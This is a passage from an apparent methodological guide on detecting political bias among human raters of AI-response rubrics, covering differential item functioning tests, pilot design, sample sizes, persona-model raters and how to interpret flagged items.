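When raters favour responses from their own side, adding the rest score to the regression would hide part of the problem. A left-leaning rater who likes a left-leaning response gives it a high score on the other items too, so the rest score already contains the favouritism. It is better to fit the model without the rest score first. The standard errors also have to allow for repeated verdicts by the same rater and on the same response.

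The regression requires a slant label for every response. The writer of mirrored responses chooses their slant in advance, but it is still worth checking that raters on both sides perceive it. Models may be poor substitutes for people in this check. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the political scientist Justin Grimmer says that models could write more neutral responses on request but could not assess bias the way his survey respondents did.

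### Earlier evidence from hate speech and toxicity ratings

Researchers have studied the own-side effect in most detail in ratings of human writing. In the hate speech corpus described earlier, annotators identified the groups each comment targeted and reported their own identities. Sachdeva and colleagues used this to test whether annotators judge comments about their own group differently.

Researchers fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, keeping the item difficulties fixed, and compared the severity of each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both sets. For a typical Black annotator, the odds of giving a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as large when a comment was about Black people as when it was about white people. For a typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97.

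The white annotators' figure is close to 1, but they may still have been biased. If all annotators rated one set of comments more leniently, the model would score those comments as less hateful. Only the difference between the two groups of annotators is safe to interpret, as with mirrored responses of unequal quality.

Political ideology also predicted how annotators treated the two sets. Liberals were relatively more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵).

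Sachdeva and colleagues also fitted a model with a term for each of the 64 combinations of annotator race and targeted race. In most cases, annotators gave higher hate ratings to comments about their own racial group. This effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, although they supplied many ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha gave no hint of these differences. It was similar among Black annotators, among white annotators and among all annotators together.

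Other researchers have found that the own-group effect is far from universal. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed the same corpus with a different method, comparing the labels that members and non-members of a group gave to comments about that group. The labels differed significantly for 16 of 29 identities, though most of the differences were mild. Members saw more hate than non-members for ten of these identities and less for the other six. The analysis did not include political groups as targets, so it doesn't show how liberals and conservatives judge attacks on their own side.

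Giorgi and colleagues also had language models play annotators with particular identities. They tested 1,950 combinations of annotator identity and target. People showed significant differences in 900 of them, but the model Solar did in only 65. Where both showed a difference, its direction and strength in the model were essentially unrelated to those in people. Solar is a small, older model and a current one might do better, but a developer who has trouble recruiting one side would have to check a model against real partisans before using it to stand in for them.

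Political attitudes can also shift ratings of different kinds of text in opposite directions. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Averaging ratings over both kinds of text could hide much of this difference.

These studies support testing for an interaction, but we can't infer from them how large it will be in a rubric pilot. The comments were not mirrored, many of them were abusive, and annotators judged hostility towards people. An AI response that argues for lower taxes may provoke a much weaker reaction.

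### Partisan ratings of one-sided AI responses

Stray and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to a test with mirrored responses. For each of 200 prompts, they had GPT-5.4 write one response from each side of the issue. The instructions, identical except for the side, told it to argue the case in about 150 words, in two or three paragraphs, and to present the arguments as facts. Participants didn't know which model had written a response or how the researchers had prompted it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, with the balanced responses for comparison.

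| | Conservative response | Liberal response | Balanced response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative side | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Liberal side | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The pattern is very similar to the invented example. Averaged over the two one-sided responses, approval is 0.605 among conservative raters and 0.615 among liberal raters, so the two groups look almost equally generous. But the interaction is (0.74 − 0.47) − (0.48 − 0.75) = 0.54, more than half the scale.

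Most of this interaction seems to come from disapproval of the other side. Participants rated responses from their own side only 0.06 higher than the balanced response, but rated responses from the opposing side 0.21 lower. The balanced response isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, though, because one of its paragraphs gives arguments the participant agrees with.

Participants rated a response that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, with a difference of at most 2% on average. This is more troubling than their approval of arguments they agree with, which is unsurprising and is not a rubric item. Many developers would want a fairness item to fail a response that presents one side's arguments as facts, but these results suggest that raters on that side might often pass it.

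The effect also varies by topic. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced response than for the one on their side. Liberals' largest reported drop was 14%, on cutting police funding. A pilot with only one or two topics could therefore produce an interaction much larger or smaller than the rubric would show in general use. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side. One wrote that there was no place for school vouchers and that people who favoured them were wrong.

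Stray and colleagues also fitted a regression with a separate coefficient for each combination of model, response type and participant side. It is similar to the model above, but it includes only an overall shift for each of the seven rating statements, so it can't show whether partisanship affects some statements more than others. Other researchers could use the public data to add a term that tests this.

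### Perceived slant by party

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people directly about slant in a larger survey, collecting the ratings behind the Model Slant dashboard mentioned earlier. According to Polarization Research Lab, the 10,007 participants compared responses from different models and made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. This is encouraging for anyone labelling responses by slant, since raters from both parties can often recognise the same direction.

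Republicans and Democrats agreed less about how strong the slant was. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* describes results for five major models from late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats in every model, and Democrats saw left-wing slant in only three of the five. Republicans may be more sensitive to left-wing slant specifically, or quicker to see slant of any kind. Because nearly all the models seemed to lean the same way, these averages can't separate the two explanations. Mirrored responses could separate them, because raters who are quick to see any slant would also see more of it in right-leaning responses.

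A rater can recognise that a response leans left and still pass it for accuracy or clarity. But the survey also asked about quality, and Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted responses higher than Democrats and independents did, while Democrats rated Democratic-slanted responses higher than the other two groups did. All three groups still gave their highest ratings to responses with no perceived slant.

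That preference for unslanted responses suggests that partisanship does not overwhelm people's other standards. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because responses were categorised by the slant evaluators perceived. Evaluators may be less likely to call a response slanted if they already think it is good. The responses were also not mirrored, so the ones they saw as slanted may have been worse in other ways.

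### Issues on which the evidence favours one side

On some issues, nobody can write honest responses of equal quality for both sides. Stray and colleagues give the example of whether climate change is occurring. A response that says no can match one that says yes in length, tone and number of citations, but not in accuracy. If the writer weakens the accurate response to make the pair more equal, raters judge two poor responses.

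The interaction is hard to interpret on such a pair. Suppose that on "supports its factual claims", left-leaning raters pass the accurate response 90% of the time and the inaccurate one 20% of the time, while right-leaning raters pass them 60% and 50% of the time. The interaction is 60 percentage points, larger than in the original example. But the left-leaning raters' verdicts are mostly correct, and we can't tell from this pair whether they assessed the evidence or just preferred the conclusion.

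Choosing questions that depend mainly on values can reduce the problem. Stray and colleagues did this, for example by asking whether to tax carbon emissions. The survey by Westwood and colleagues included the death penalty. Hall thinks people may agree about the basic facts on that issue but disagree about which values matter most. But facts and values are hard to separate completely. An argument for a carbon tax usually includes a claim about how much it would reduce emissions, and the evidence for that claim may be better or worse than the evidence on the other side.

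Public support can help exclude fringe positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a blog post that re-examines a Washington Post test, kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a reasonable way to find questions the public disagrees about, but a popular answer can still have little evidence to support it.

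The people who check whether a pair of responses is equal in quality have political views, as expert panellists do. Matching the responses on features the checkers can count, such as claims, sources and sentences about the opposing view, leaves less to their judgment.

Another option is to use the same text twice and change only the political label. For instance, a response could summarise a bill from "a Republican senator" in one version and "a Democratic senator" in the other. Because the evidence and argument are the same, any interaction must come from the label. This test is narrower, however, since raters may react differently to an argument they dislike than to a party they dislike.

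A rubric that covers factual disputes can't completely avoid uneven evidence, but the pilot can balance the whole set of questions instead of each pair. It can include as many questions where the evidence is awkward for the left as for the right. Raters who follow the evidence will pass the accurate responses on both kinds of question, while raters who follow their politics will do well on the questions that suit their side and badly on the others.

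## Planning the pilot

The running example in this section is a pilot of a 30-item rubric on 40 responses. The responses cover ten disputed topics, with four on each: a sound left-leaning response, its right-leaning mirror image, and a version of each with a planted fault. The faults are there so that most items produce both passes and fails.

An item that nearly every response passes provides little information. If raters pass 90% of responses, a pilot needs about 2.8 times as many ratings to measure a political gap in logits as precisely as it would at a 50% pass rate. Scott and colleagues cite simulations in which DIF was harder to detect on items with lopsided scores, though false alarms did not become more common.

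Giving a model different instructions can produce varied responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an uncensored model answer prompts about gender as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, with empathy, with a focus on equality, or with no instruction. The responses varied in slant but did not form mirrored pairs, because no instruction asked for a Democratic voter's answer.

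### Measuring rater ideology

A pilot can group raters by party, by their place on a left-right scale, or by their positions on the issues covered in the responses. Party is simple to ask about in a two-party country. A scale also covers people who support no party, and it lets the analyst treat ideology as a matter of degree.

Neither measure reveals much about a rater's view of a particular topic. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% in their confidence in banks. Liberal and conservative raters who score a response about trust in banks may therefore have similar opinions on that topic.

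Issue positions are more direct. Stray and colleagues used them to group their raters, and *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) asked raters about both party and global warming. But someone can be on the left about taxes and on the right about policing, so who is in each group changes from topic to topic. A reasonable compromise is to recruit by party or scale and ask the issue questions at the end, when they can no longer influence the scores. Recruitment platforms often have members' politics on file already, which avoids reminding raters of their side just before they start.

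Very fine categories leave some groups too small to analyse. Giorgi and colleagues, for instance, found no significant differences for hate speech annotators who called themselves extremely liberal. Ali and colleagues used a five-point scale, then merged "conservative" with "rather conservative" and did the same on the liberal side.

### American and German raters

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through the platform Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. They aimed for political balance but ended up with 587 liberals, 300 people in the centre and 208 conservatives. A pilot can avoid this imbalance by setting a quota for each group and closing the liberal one when it is full.

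Participants in both countries used the same scale from liberal to conservative. In American politics "liberal" means left-wing, but in Germany it is also the usual word for free-market politics, so a German who wants lower taxes might choose it. A left-right scale would have been clearer. The German sample was also unbalanced by party, with 135 people naming the Greens and 112 naming the CDU/CSU, the AfD or the FDP combined. The analysis estimated one conservative effect for both countries together, so we can't tell whether the effect exists in each country. A pilot outside the US should use categories that local raters recognise and report each country separately.

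Each participant rated five responses on five dimensions. The table shows the odds of a higher rating relative to those of liberals, adjusted for country, gender, age and ethnicity.

| Dimension | Centre | Conservatives | p-value for conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
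| Emotional awareness | 1.07 | 1.27 | 0.01 |

Ali and colleagues describe the two significant differences as ratings about 27 or 28% higher, but these percentages are increases in the odds. An odds ratio of 1.28 would raise a 50% chance to 56%. It equals 0.25 logits, well below the 0.43 at which ETS class B begins. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the ten political comparisons in the table. Ali and colleagues also didn't match raters on their other scores, so their analysis is not a DIF test.

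Each response also had only about three raters, so most comparisons between liberals and conservatives involve different responses. Random assignment makes these comparisons fair on average, but using different responses adds noise and leaves too little data to measure agreement between the sides on the same response. Ali and colleagues do report agreement within each side on toxicity, with an alpha of 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives.

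Small differences between raters may still matter in training. The researchers trained two versions of each of seven models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and one on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The liberal-trained versions scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness on a 0-to-1 scale (p = 0.010).

In the same study, training on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. However, the three-point and binary ratings were converted from the five-point ones, and the binary version dropped every neutral answer. The result suggests that discarding detail after collecting it makes training less effective, but we can't infer that people give better ratings on a five-point scale. Extra levels seem to help DIF detection only modestly. Allahyari, Jafari and Bagheri (2016), in *A Simulation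 Study to Assess the Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, found that going from three levels to five raised the chance of detecting DIF by about 8%.

### Including independents

Adding a third group of the same size raises the cost of a pilot by half without making the comparison between left and right any more precise. It is mainly useful for showing whether ratings shift gradually from left to right or one side differs from the rest. On sensitivity in the table above, people in the centre fall about halfway between liberals and conservatives, as one would expect if ideology had a steady effect. On toxicity, liberals fall between the centre and conservatives, which looks more like noise.

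Independents also belong in the pilot if they will later use the rubric. In the ratings of offensive comments described earlier, they agreed with other groups better than partisans did, so a pilot without them could make the future rater pool look more divided than it is. They aren't a neutral standard, though, and many American independents lean towards a party. Asking which party they feel closer to would separate the leaners from the rest.

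### Age, education and religion

Left-leaning and right-leaning raters usually differ in more than their politics. In the hate speech corpus, Giorgi and colleagues found that older and religious annotators tended to label more content as hateful, while atheists and people with PhDs labelled less. A political gap on an item about harm could therefore come partly from age, religion or education.

In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, people aged 51 to 60 rated helpfulness about 0.52 logits lower than people aged 18 to 30. If 40% of a pilot's right-leaning raters and 10% of its left-leaning raters are in the older group, and everyone else is in the younger group, the right-leaning raters will look about 0.16 logits stricter on helpfulness even if politics has no effect.

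Rater traits such as race can hide a political gap. Black participants rated sensitivity 0.46 logits higher than white participants did. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, so a left-leaning group that includes many of them will look more generous, which will mask part of the difference between liberals and conservatives.

Quotas for age and education within each political group reduce the problem, but they make the groups less typical, since young secular conservatives may not score like other conservatives. The alternative is to adjust for these traits in the regression. Luo and colleagues did this with 398 raters who judged whether sentences from the news presented global warming as a serious concern. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as non-Republicans to say that a sentence presented it that way. Democrats were slightly less likely to say so, but their effect shrank when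 the model included other traits.

The gap is worth reporting both with and without adjustment. A developer who wants to know what would happen if more conservatives joined the rater pool needs the unadjusted gap, because adding them would also change the pool's mix of ages and religions. The adjusted gap is more useful for working out whether politics is the cause.

### How many raters to recruit

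Verdicts by the same rater tend to resemble one another, so 600 ratings from a few people contain less information than 600 ratings from 600 people. The usual correction is:

effective ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of ratings is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses each rater scores and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same rater on one item. Suppose each political group supplies 600 ratings per item and ρ is 0.1. If 15 raters per group score all 40 responses, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, which leaves about 122 effective ratings. If 60 raters per group score 10 responses each, the divisor is 1.9, which leaves about 316. Both designs give each response 15 ratings from each group.

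The table shows the consequences for an item that about half of the responses pass, tested at the 5% level.

| | 15 raters per group, 40 responses each | 60 raters per group, 10 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ratings per group | 122 | 316 |
| Standard error of the political gap (logits) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.43 | 39% | 77% |
| Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.64 | 71% | 98% |

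Giving the 15 raters more responses would barely help, because their effective number of ratings can never exceed 15 / 0.1 = 150. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until the data come in. If it were 0.3, the two designs would have only 47 and 162 effective ratings. Clustering does less harm to the test for own-side favouritism, because each rater scores responses from both sides, so their general severity cancels out.

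Fatigue is another reason to prefer more raters. The median participant in Ali and colleagues' study took about 10 minutes to give 25 ratings. At that pace, a rater would need two hours to score 10 responses on 30 items, and eight hours to score 40.

The sets of 10 responses should overlap so that the many-facet model can compare raters who scored different sets. Drawing each rater's set at random, with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning responses, produces this overlap. Both political groups should receive the same sets.

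### Published guidance on DIF sample sizes

Scott and colleagues found no established rule for sample size but suggest at least 200 people per group for logistic regression. Each person answers an item once in the questionnaires they reviewed, so a rubric pilot would need 200 effective ratings per group. If each rater scores 10 responses and ratings from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, this takes 38 raters per group. At that correlation, the 15-rater design can't reach 200 effective ratings, however many responses each rater scores.

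When the groups are unequal, the smaller one limits the precision. In *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram*, Linacre gives an example with groups of 100 and 1,000 people, where a gap must reach 0.4 logits to be significant. Two groups of about 180 would give the same precision with a third of the people. If conservatives are hard to recruit for the pilot, adding more liberals therefore helps little.

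Other sample-size recommendations vary with the method and the type of item. *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires*, a simulation study, found that 500 people (400 in one group and 100 in the other) were enough for items with three levels, and 300 (200 and 100) for items with five or seven. Allahyari and colleagues found that the chance of detecting DIF fell below 36% when the quality being measured was strongly skewed in opposite directions in the two groups. This matters less in a rubric pilot, because both groups score the same responses.

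A developer can also estimate the sample size by simulation, which handles overlapping sets of raters and responses better than a formula does. *Sample size planning for complex study designs* is a tutorial on this approach, whose examples include a science test that might favour physics graduates over biology graduates. For a pilot, the analyst would generate artificial verdicts with a known political gap, run the planned analysis on them and record whether it flagged the item. Repeating this many times with different numbers of raters shows how many raters the pilot needs.

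### Dividing the budget between raters and responses

Studies of annotation budgets mostly measure how many ratings are needed to tell which of two models is closer to human judgment. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, report that adding raters per response is often more effective than adding responses. More than 10 raters per response and 1,000 or fewer ratings in total were often enough. The best balance between raters and responses depended mainly on the measure. For accuracy against the majority verdict, one or two raters per response worked best in four of five datasets, while a measure that compared the whole distribution of verdicts needed 40 or more. A political pilot also depends on the distribution, since a majority verdict does not show who disagreed.

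Those results treat every rating as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the same people rating many responses. For toxicity ratings given in batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Rating counts based on the earlier work are therefore probably too low.

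*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) provides some evidence for spreading ratings over more items. In its simulations, spreading a fixed budget this way worked better than concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was significant at 14. The aim was to predict a whole panel's labels across a broad set of material.

A similar reason to use many responses in a pilot is that the political gap on an item may vary from one response to the next. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 logit. With 40 responses, it raises the standard error in the 60-rater design from 0.16 to 0.22 when generalising beyond those responses. Recruiting more raters can't remove this uncertainty. Using 80 responses, with each rater still scoring 10, would reduce the standard error to 0.19 without adding ratings. Each response would then have only seven or eight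 ratings from each side, and somebody would have to write 40 more responses.

### Setting thresholds and correcting for many tests

Testing 30 items with no political effect at the 5% level would produce 1.5 false flags on average, with a 79% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an item would need a p-value below 0.0017 to be flagged. This makes false flags rare, but the 60-rater pilot would then detect only 33% of true gaps of 0.43 logits and 81% of true gaps of 0.64 logits. The 15-rater pilot would detect 26% of the 0.64-logit gaps.

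The Holm-Bonferroni method, which Giorgi and colleagues used, is slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold a little after each significant result. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction usually flags more items than either. It probably suits a first pilot best, because a false flag only means that the developer checks the item again. The split-half check described earlier is another safeguard, though each half has less statistical power.

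Before collecting any data, the developer should write down the correction, the minimum gap size, the main comparisons and the rules for excluding raters, because removing even a few people can change the result. Ali and colleagues excluded about 25% of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving uniform ratings. With similar losses, a pilot would need to recruit 80 people per group to keep 60. Excluding people for uniform ratings is risky, since a rater who dislikes a response for political reasons may give it low scores on everything. The developer should also check how many people each rule removes from each political side.

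An item may still have a political rater effect even if the pilot does not flag it. With 15 raters per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.50 logits either side of the estimate, so even an estimated gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 0.43. With 60 per group, the interval extends 0.31 logits, so the pilot can rule out a gap of 0.43 if the estimate is below about 0.12. An item with no true gap would meet this condition only 54% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 86 raters per group. The plan should therefore allow for inconclusive results on some items.

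### Holding back responses for a retest

The developer will want to retest flagged items after rewriting them, so it makes sense to prepare about 20 extra responses and keep them out of the first round. Otherwise the new wording may work only on the original 40 responses.

The retest should also include the old wording, because flagged items tend to look worse than they are. In the 15-rater pilot, an item with a true gap of 0.43 logits is flagged only when chance makes the gap look larger, and its estimate averages about 0.68 when it is flagged. In a second round, the estimate would fall to about 0.43, a drop of more than a third, even if the rewrite changed nothing. To avoid mistaking this drop for an effect of the rewrite, a new set of raters should be randomly split between the old and new wordings, half to each.

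### Interviewing raters

The statistics can show that two groups use an item differently, but not how each group interprets it. In a cognitive interview, a standard method for testing survey questions, a rater scores a response and then explains the score. The interviewer might ask what the rater took "harmful" to mean and which sentence in the response decided the score.

The sensitivity item on which Ali and colleagues found a political difference would be a good candidate for the pilot. Its definition covers thoughtful, encouraging and open responses that promote personal growth and transparent conversation. Conservatives and liberals may have weighed these qualities differently, and a few interviews could show which qualities each group had in mind.

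A few interviews can be enough. If 20% of right-leaning raters misread an item in the same way, eight interviews with right-leaning raters have an 83% chance of including at least one who misreads it. Interviews before the pilot would catch wording that confuses everybody, and interviews afterwards could focus on the flagged items. It is best to mix in some unflagged items without telling the interviewers which are which. Scott and colleagues found many studies that explained DIF after the fact but only a few in which reviewers looked for reasons without knowing the results.

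Raters don't always know or admit why they reached a verdict. A rater who fails a response because of its conclusion may blame its tone. Showing the same rater a mirrored response can help reveal this. If the rater objects to a phrase in one response but accepts its equivalent in the other, the phrase is probably not the whole reason for the verdict.

### Language models as partisan raters

A cheaper option is to replace human raters with a language model told to answer as a liberal or a conservative. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that researchers have discussed using such personas to pretest questionnaires. But the personas would have to differ from each other in the same ways real partisans do to reveal political rater effects.

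In surveys, simulated people with different politics often differ too much. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that political views explained 60 to 69% of the variation in simulated attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas exaggerated the gap between parties and understated the variety within them. Their answers on different issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the models on every measure, so newer models have not solved the problem. Adjusting the answers within each party removed the excess gap but not the excess correlation, and the adjustment requires human data.

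Personas also miss real differences. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), models given the respondents' profiles still missed 55% of the group differences found among people. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. These findings are compatible with the exaggeration in other studies, since a model may overstate well-known divisions and overlook less familiar ones. A persona pilot could therefore flag sound items and miss items that do have a political rater effect.

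Results are no better on rating tasks, which are closer to a rubric pilot. In the study by Giorgi and colleagues, Solar's personas mostly failed to reproduce the differences between human annotators. The correlation with the human differences was also close to zero for three other models, between −0.14 and 0.11. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that models used only some of the demographic traits in a persona and tended to drift towards the aggregate view.

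The choice of model can change the conclusion. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), left-leaning personas of Llama-3.1-8B labelled more content as hateful than right-leaning ones did, whichever political group the content attacked. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, personas on each side were more sensitive to attacks on their own side. A developer who used only Llama-3.1-8B would conclude that the left is stricter in general and miss the own-side favouritism found with the other two models.

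None of these studies tested rubric items, so the size of the errors in a pilot is unknown. Replacing human raters with persona models would save too little to justify that risk. The 60-rater design needs 120 people for about two hours each, which costs $2,880 at the $12 an hour that Luo and colleagues paid, before platform fees and exclusions. Even a smaller human pilot may be preferable to persona models, as *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that small, unrepresentative human samples have often given more accurate insights than model-generated data. Before paying anyone, the developer can still use persona models in a rehearsal to find broken survey forms, contradictory instructions and items that every response passes.

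## What a flagged item means

A developer who has run the pilot has a list of flagged items, and may be inclined to treat them all as faulty. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An item should record only the quality of the response.
2. At equal quality, left-leaning and right-leaning raters score this item differently.
3. Therefore the item records something other than quality.

The second premise can fail even though both groups score the same responses, because a DIF test's adjustment for general severity can be wrong. For example, if the right-leaning raters are older and dislike chatty prose, the only style item in a rubric about facts will show a gap unrelated to politics. The choice of zero point can also make the test flag a sound item, as in the Rasch example.

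The first premise requires each response to have a definite amount of the quality being rated. This is true for "is under 300 words" but doubtful for "gives due weight to the people affected", since people with different values will disagree about what weight is due. When they do, "equal quality" has no agreed meaning for that item.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't show whose scores are inaccurate. One group may be scoring quality accurately while the other makes mistakes, in which case the item's wording may be fine.

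### DIF and bias

Testing organisations use "DIF" for the statistical result and "bias" for a judgment about its cause. According to Zieky, a question is unfair only if the difference comes from something unrelated to what the question is meant to measure. On a licensing exam for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same overall score do. If every nurse ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the DIF. The same question might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

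In an online textbook chapter, Derek Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. In his account, statistics are first used to establish whether there is a difference and whether it is large enough to matter, and people who know the subject then have to explain it.

For this second stage, ETS uses several reviewers who had no part in the test. When it finds a class C question after students have taken the test but before it reports their scores, these reviewers examine the question, and people from outside ETS join some of the sessions. If they think the question may be unfair, ETS removes it from the scores. A rubric developer could copy this by giving flagged items to reviewers from both political sides who didn't write them. The reviewers should be free to say they see no reason for the gap, since ACT's panels usually find none.

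### Three causes of a political gap

Ambiguous wording is the simplest cause. Suppose the item is "reports the mainstream view" and a response about rent control describes what most economists think. Left-leaning raters pass the response because they take "mainstream" to mean expert opinion, while right-leaning raters fail it because they take the word to mean public opinion. If the developer asked about expert opinion and public opinion separately, the groups would agree on both. In this case the item itself is faulty, and the obvious fix is to reword it.

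A gap can also appear because one group makes more mistakes. Suppose the item is "describes both parties' positions correctly", which anyone can check against the party platforms. Of 100 responses, 40 misstate the Republican position and 60 are correct. Right-leaning raters know that position better, so they wrongly pass only 8 of the 40, while left-leaning raters wrongly pass 24. Each group passes 57 of the 60 correct responses. Right-leaning raters therefore pass 65 of the 100 responses and left-leaning raters pass 81, an odds ratio of about 2.3. If the groups score the other items alike, that ratio is large enough to put the item in class C.

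Like the gap on the breast cancer question, this one comes from knowledge that the item is supposed to draw on, so rewriting the item would be a mistake. The left-leaning raters need a summary of the platforms to check the responses against. If most of the errors had concerned the Democratic position, the right-leaning raters would probably have needed it instead.

The hardest gaps to deal with come from value judgments. For example, an item might require that a response "gives due weight to the people affected", and a response about an abortion ban might discuss women's health and income but not the fetus. A rater who regards the fetus as a person would fail the response and one who doesn't would pass it, even though both understand the item and have read the response correctly. The developer could replace "people" with "women" or with "women and unborn children", but either change would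 settle the dispute in one side's favour.

To find out what caused the gap, a developer can define the disputed term and have new raters score the same responses, or check the verdicts against an outside answer key if one exists. If the gap remains after the term is clearly defined and no answer key is possible, the most likely explanation is a difference in values. On many items, such as "avoids harmful framing", the gap will have more than one cause.

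### Asking for raters' own views or imposing a standard

Whether a difference in values is a problem depends on what the developer wants from the raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own views, so the results work like a survey. Prescriptive instructions set one standard that raters must apply even if they disagree with it.

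A political gap between raters means different things depending on the instructions. If the instructions are descriptive, the gap may be what the developer hoped to learn about, but it could also come from carelessness, and without a right answer it is hard to tell which. If they are prescriptive, either some raters misapplied the standard or the standard was inadequate.

Röttger and colleagues tested the approaches on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every post as hateful or not.

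| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row is the most relevant to rubrics. A typical rubric item is phrased as a standard but has at most one line of explanation. In the experiment, people given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts the two groups disagreed about. An item like "avoids harmful framing" is therefore likely to collect personal opinions, even if the developer thinks of it as a common standard.

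A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a detailed standard consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard is fair. Röttger and colleagues did not compare raters by politics. Somebody still has to choose the standard, whether a company's policy team or an expert panel like Forum AI's, which votes when it can't agree. Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority views. But because the standard is written down, critics can read and dispute it.

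Writing such a standard takes a lot of work. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. No guidelines cover every case, and raters use their own judgment for the rest, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of raters even when the instructions are prescriptive.

A developer who wants a prescriptive rubric has to state who counts as a person affected in the abortion item and defend that choice publicly. If the rubric is meant to be descriptive, the developer can keep the wording and treat the split between raters as the result.

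### Conflicting criteria in CoVal

OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains many conflicts of this kind because members of the public helped write the criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and gave them prompts on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Language models then filtered out unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt.

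Some of the criteria contradict each other. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wants it. Two others are that it should include the relevant Islamic context and that it should mention the drawbacks for women. On a prompt from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women, participants on average rated both a neutral, non-judgmental tone and a clear moral objection positively. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the differences as irreconcilable. In *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier account of the same study, OpenAI accepts that on some questions no single default behaviour will satisfy everyone.

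Participants rated how much they wanted each criterion, whereas a DIF test detects disagreement about whether a response meets it. A Muslim and a secular rater could agree every time about whether a response includes Islamic context, yet disagree about whether including it is good. A pilot would find no DIF in that item, but awarding points for it would still favour one side's idea of a good response. Rubric developers should therefore also ask raters whether each item belongs in the rubric and whether it should add or subtract points.

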